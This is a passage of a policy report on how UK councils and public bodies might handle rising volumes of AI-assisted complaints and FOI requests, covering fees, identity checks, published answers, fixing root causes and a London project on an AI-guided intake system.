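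The change will also let Dorset reduce a complaint to what it considers the key points and answer only those. That could save more work than the form does, and it matches the approach in the complaints codes if residents can see and correct the list of points.

### Fees and identity checks

People can complain to councils, hospitals and ombudsmen for free, and most FOI requests cost nothing. Public bodies can charge an FOI requester for things like copying and postage, but a flat fee for making a request would need a change in the law. Such a fee would probably reduce the number of requests quickly, but it would do little about their length, because a two-line request would cost the same as a twenty-page one.

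Identity checks deal with a narrower problem, one person sending many complaints under different names. The press regulator IPSO, which is not a public body, may have had this problem in 2026. The trade publication Press Gazette reports suspicions that someone used AI to file multiple complaints from fake people through a platform called Newscord. According to Newscord, people have generated more than 100,000 complaints with a service that writes a detailed letter at the click of a button.

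An identity check would stop fake complainants but not a real person who used AI to write one complaint. It would therefore do little about the letters in the Guardian's report, which mostly came from ordinary people with their own grievances. It could also deter a care worker who wants to report abuse anonymously, and it would exclude people without a passport or driving licence.

Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding digital identity to the services most exposed to flooding. A service that knows who is applying can enforce a limit per person. It can also fill in details the government already holds, which could make the process easier for genuine users. This helps more with a tax return than with a complaint, because the most important information in a complaint is what went wrong, and the government usually doesn't have that on file.

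### Answering once and fixing the cause

mySociety's alternative to rationing is to make one person's request useful to others. Its website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes FOI requests together with the answers, so the next person can find the information without asking for it. Its FixMyStreet site does the same for potholes and broken street lights, because a resident who can see an existing report has less reason to send another.

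Publishing information in advance reduces the number of requests without making any of them harder to send. It works best when many people want the same information. Ceredigion has extended its own deadline for acknowledging FOI requests from two working days to five, partly to give officers time to coordinate when many people ask about one high-profile issue. The council could also publish a single answer and direct later requesters to it. A public log of lift faults would already have given Ms A some of the information she asked for in her letter, though it could not have settled her claim for compensation.

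Repairing the lift is better still. If 25 households in her block complained about it, replying by hand as in the earlier example would take about 62 hours, including repeat letters. A notice with a realistic repair date might prevent some of those complaints, and offering compensation to every affected tenant might prevent more. mySociety calls for the same approach on a larger scale. It wants MPs' offices to learn collectively from their casework, and an improved ombudsman that can support collective fixes.

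Claire Archibald of the law firm Browne Jacobson told Schools Week that school complaints are a "symptom" and "not the disease itself". She attributed them to damaged relationships and poor communication. Irwin Mitchell's *What can the government do to reduce the 'tsunami' of trivial complaints* (2025) notes that many parents complain to other organisations without waiting for the school to respond. Settling the problem early would therefore save time for both the school and those organisations.

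An overloaded office has little time to fix the problems that cause complaints. Steve Murcer, a Dorset councillor, worried that the council "can't put things right because we are too busy dealing with complaints". A complaints team also can't fix some causes, such as a shortage of social workers. Some complaints arise even when the council has done nothing wrong. For example, a driver may dislike a parking penalty that the council issued correctly.

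### The London project

London boroughs have looked at changing how they receive requests. The London Office of Technology & Innovation (LOTI) ran a project from April 2026 on how councils could use AI agents to deal with residents directly. It covered requests for information and personal data, council tax, and first contact with adult social care. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* lists the project as completed.

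LOTI proposes a shared "front door" that the boroughs would run themselves. Software would guide the resident through the request, ask for missing evidence, summarise the answers and flag risks, then pass a structured file to the council's existing case system. Boroughs could reuse the software across services rather than build a separate tool for each. The project does not allow a resident's own chatbot to connect to a council's systems.

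The software could ask Ms A what was broken, how long it had been broken, and whether anyone in the home was at risk. She would need no legal language, and the officer would start with the dates and the missed appointments. This could reduce reading time and the need for clarification, but it would not limit the number of requests, and an easier process might increase it. The summaries could also omit things, as other AI summaries do, and residents without internet access would need another way to complain.

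The front door is still only under consideration. LOTI has surveyed suppliers through the trade association techUK, worked with Barking and Dagenham Council on ways to build it, and given its members indicative timetables. Its next steps are advocacy and sharing knowledge between boroughs.
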